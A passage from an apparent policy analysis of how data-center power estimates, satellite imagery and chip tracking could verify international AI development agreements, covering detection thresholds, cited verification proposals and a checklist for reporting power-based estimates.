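| 10¹⁷ | 51 | 150 kW | 73 kW | 42 kW |

No single power limit can replace the top row. A 148 MW limit would allow a GB200 site with 3.5 times the permitted computing power. A 42 MW limit would catch that site, but also A100 sites with only 14,000 H100e, less than a third of what the rule allows.

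Ranking by power would put even two of today's largest sites in the wrong order of computing power. Epoch AI's overview lists Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW and 818,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), and OpenAI's Abilene site at 824 MW and 1,019,000 H100e. A 900 MW limit would apply only to New Carlisle, although Abilene has 25% more computing power.

It would be more sensible for a regulator to set a low power limit and use it only to choose sites for closer inspection, since a few unnecessary visits to old sites do little harm. But the limit would have to keep falling as efficiency improved. With efficiency growing by 25% to 40% a year, the 42 MW limit would drop to 10 MW in roughly four to six and a half years. At the efficiency Epoch AI expects for Omaha's Building 5, it would need to be 10 MW by mid-2028. The smallest sites that satellites can reliably find are also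 about 10 MW.

### How verification proposals use power

Most proposals for verifying AI treaties rely mainly on tracking chips and use power as secondary evidence. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers. They argue that only a few companies make the chips and their key components, so supply is relatively easy to monitor, while secret sites may be hard to find. Developers are also getting better at training a model across several data centers, so the size of any one building matters less.

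The approach begins with a country's own report of its chips and with physical inspections, where inspectors count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Inspections could start at once, but only if governments let inspectors in. Later, chips could prove their location by answering signals from servers around the world, because the response time limits how far away a chip could be. This would require stronger chip security, since anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

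The argument about distributed training particularly weakens the case for power thresholds. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a smaller group that could join others in a large training run. By the conversion table's figures, 5,000 H100s need only about 7 MW. Scher and Thiergart still recommend monitoring data centers as well as chips, so the disagreement is about which method to rely on most.

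The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lists power monitoring as a way to locate existing chips, along with supply-chain tracking, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. It would prohibit groups of chips totaling more than 16 H100 equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s need 23 kW of IT power. The 20 MW that the declaration test cannot detect could power GB200s with about 1,500 times the computing power of that limit, so inspectors can't use the test to enforce it. The test could only help them decide where to look first.

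Baker and colleagues propose putting power meters and other sensors inside known data centers to check what the chips are doing. Inspectors would rerun some of the declared work on trusted computers, estimate how much computing all the declared work required, and compare that with what the meters recorded. Unexplained electricity use would suggest undeclared work. This method requires good models of how much power each task should use and sensors that the owner can't tamper with, and both need more research.

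Because this method measures use, it could catch a country that declared all its chips honestly but trained a prohibited model on them. The declaration test measures only capacity and would miss this violation. Neither the presence nor the use of chips in an unknown building would be revealed by this method. To find hidden data centers, Baker and colleagues rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, and consider satellite images a less robust supplement.

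Koopmanschap and Barten look most closely at how power use could reveal hidden sites. An electricity company's records would show a large load that stays nearly constant day and night, unlike that of most commercial buildings. The smaller the site, the more other customers have a similar load.

| Size of hidden site | Power they assume | What else has a similar load |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Other large data centers, cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chemical plants |
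| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses |
| 100 H100e | 100 kW | Millions of American businesses |

Even a constant load of 10 MW doesn't show that a site runs AI, since it could be a cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. A mine of that average size could hold about 90,000 H100 equivalents if it had GB200s instead of mining equipment.

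The satellite evidence is also too thin to support a firm boundary at 10 MW. It comes from one image classifier, which found every data center above 10 MW in its test but missed all four below that size. The largest of those four was 3.2 MW, so the classifier wasn't tested on sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, they would not rule out that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e could go undetected.

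### Power as an independent check

The best reason to include power in a verification system is that power estimates and chip records fail for different reasons. A country that falsifies a register, buys smuggled chips or persuades a seller to keep quiet must still supply the chips with electricity and get rid of their heat. Hiding a large site from both checks takes two separate efforts, and a mistake in either could expose it.

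Satellite estimates also don't require the inspected country's permission, whereas utility records do, which makes the records less useful when a government won't cooperate. Koopmanschap and Barten regard the two methods as independent. A building that looks ordinary from above may still draw an unusual amount of power, and a site that generates its own electricity may still have visible cooling. A government could try to defeat both methods by using off-grid power and concealing the cooling, but this gets harder as the site gets larger.

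Power also limits how much computing power a site can have, even when the analyst knows nothing about its chips. A site with 20 MW of IT power can't run more than about 24,000 H100e if its chips are GB200s, or 80,000 if they are Rubins. This limit can show that a site is too small to matter for a particular rule, but it doesn't prove that a declaration is honest. The limit rises when a more efficient chip appears.

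The check is independent only if the power figure wasn't calculated from the chip count. When Epoch AI knows how many chips a site holds, it often calculates the IT power from them, which it considers more reliable than counting cooling units. This is sensible for a database, but it can't test a declaration, because power calculated from the declared chips will always agree with them. Epoch's cooling model also depends partly on chip counts, because some of the values used to tune it came from them. This matters little if the reference sites are in other countries and their chip counts are sound, but an analyst should not calibrate the model on sites in the country being tested.

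Scher and Thiergart are right that tracking chips is a better foundation than measuring power, since a limit as low as 16 H100e can't be enforced without a record of individual chips. Measuring power is most useful for chips that a country bought before tracking began and for large sites that inspectors can't enter, because the record is weakest there.

### What a sound estimate must report

To judge a power-based estimate, readers need to see how the analyst converted megawatts to chips. The table lists what to report, with the declaration of 200,000 A100s and the estimate of 250 MW as the example.

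| What to report | In the example |
|---|---|
| The power figure, its type, source and date | 250 MW of IT power, from cooling equipment in a dated satellite image |
| Any conversion from facility power | None; otherwise, the peak PUE |
| How much of the building is in use | Assumed full; at 76% occupancy, IT power in use would be 190 MW |
| IT power per chip and the overhead | 926 watts per A100, including a factor of 1.14 (range 1.00 to 1.35) |
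| Possible chips and the evidence for each | A100s declared; H100s and GB200s not ruled out |
| What any shares refer to | Shares of IT power, not of chips or H100e |
| The performance measure | Peak 8-bit operations per second, without sparsity |
| The remainder in both units | 65 MW: 31,000 to 70,000 chips, or 22,000 to 79,000 H100e |
| What the range means | Covers the listed chips only, with the power figure held at 250 MW |
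| The smallest remainder that would fail the test | 110 MW, with one false alarm in twenty |
| Inputs taken from the declaration | The type and number of chips, but not the power |
| What would make the estimate out of date | New cooling equipment, a refit or a more efficient chip |

Occupancy alone could change the verdict. If the building is 76% full, the remainder shrinks from 65 MW to 5 MW, and the declaration fits almost perfectly. If it is full, the 65 MW remainder is too small to justify an accusation but is a good reason to ask for a count and a random sample of the chips.
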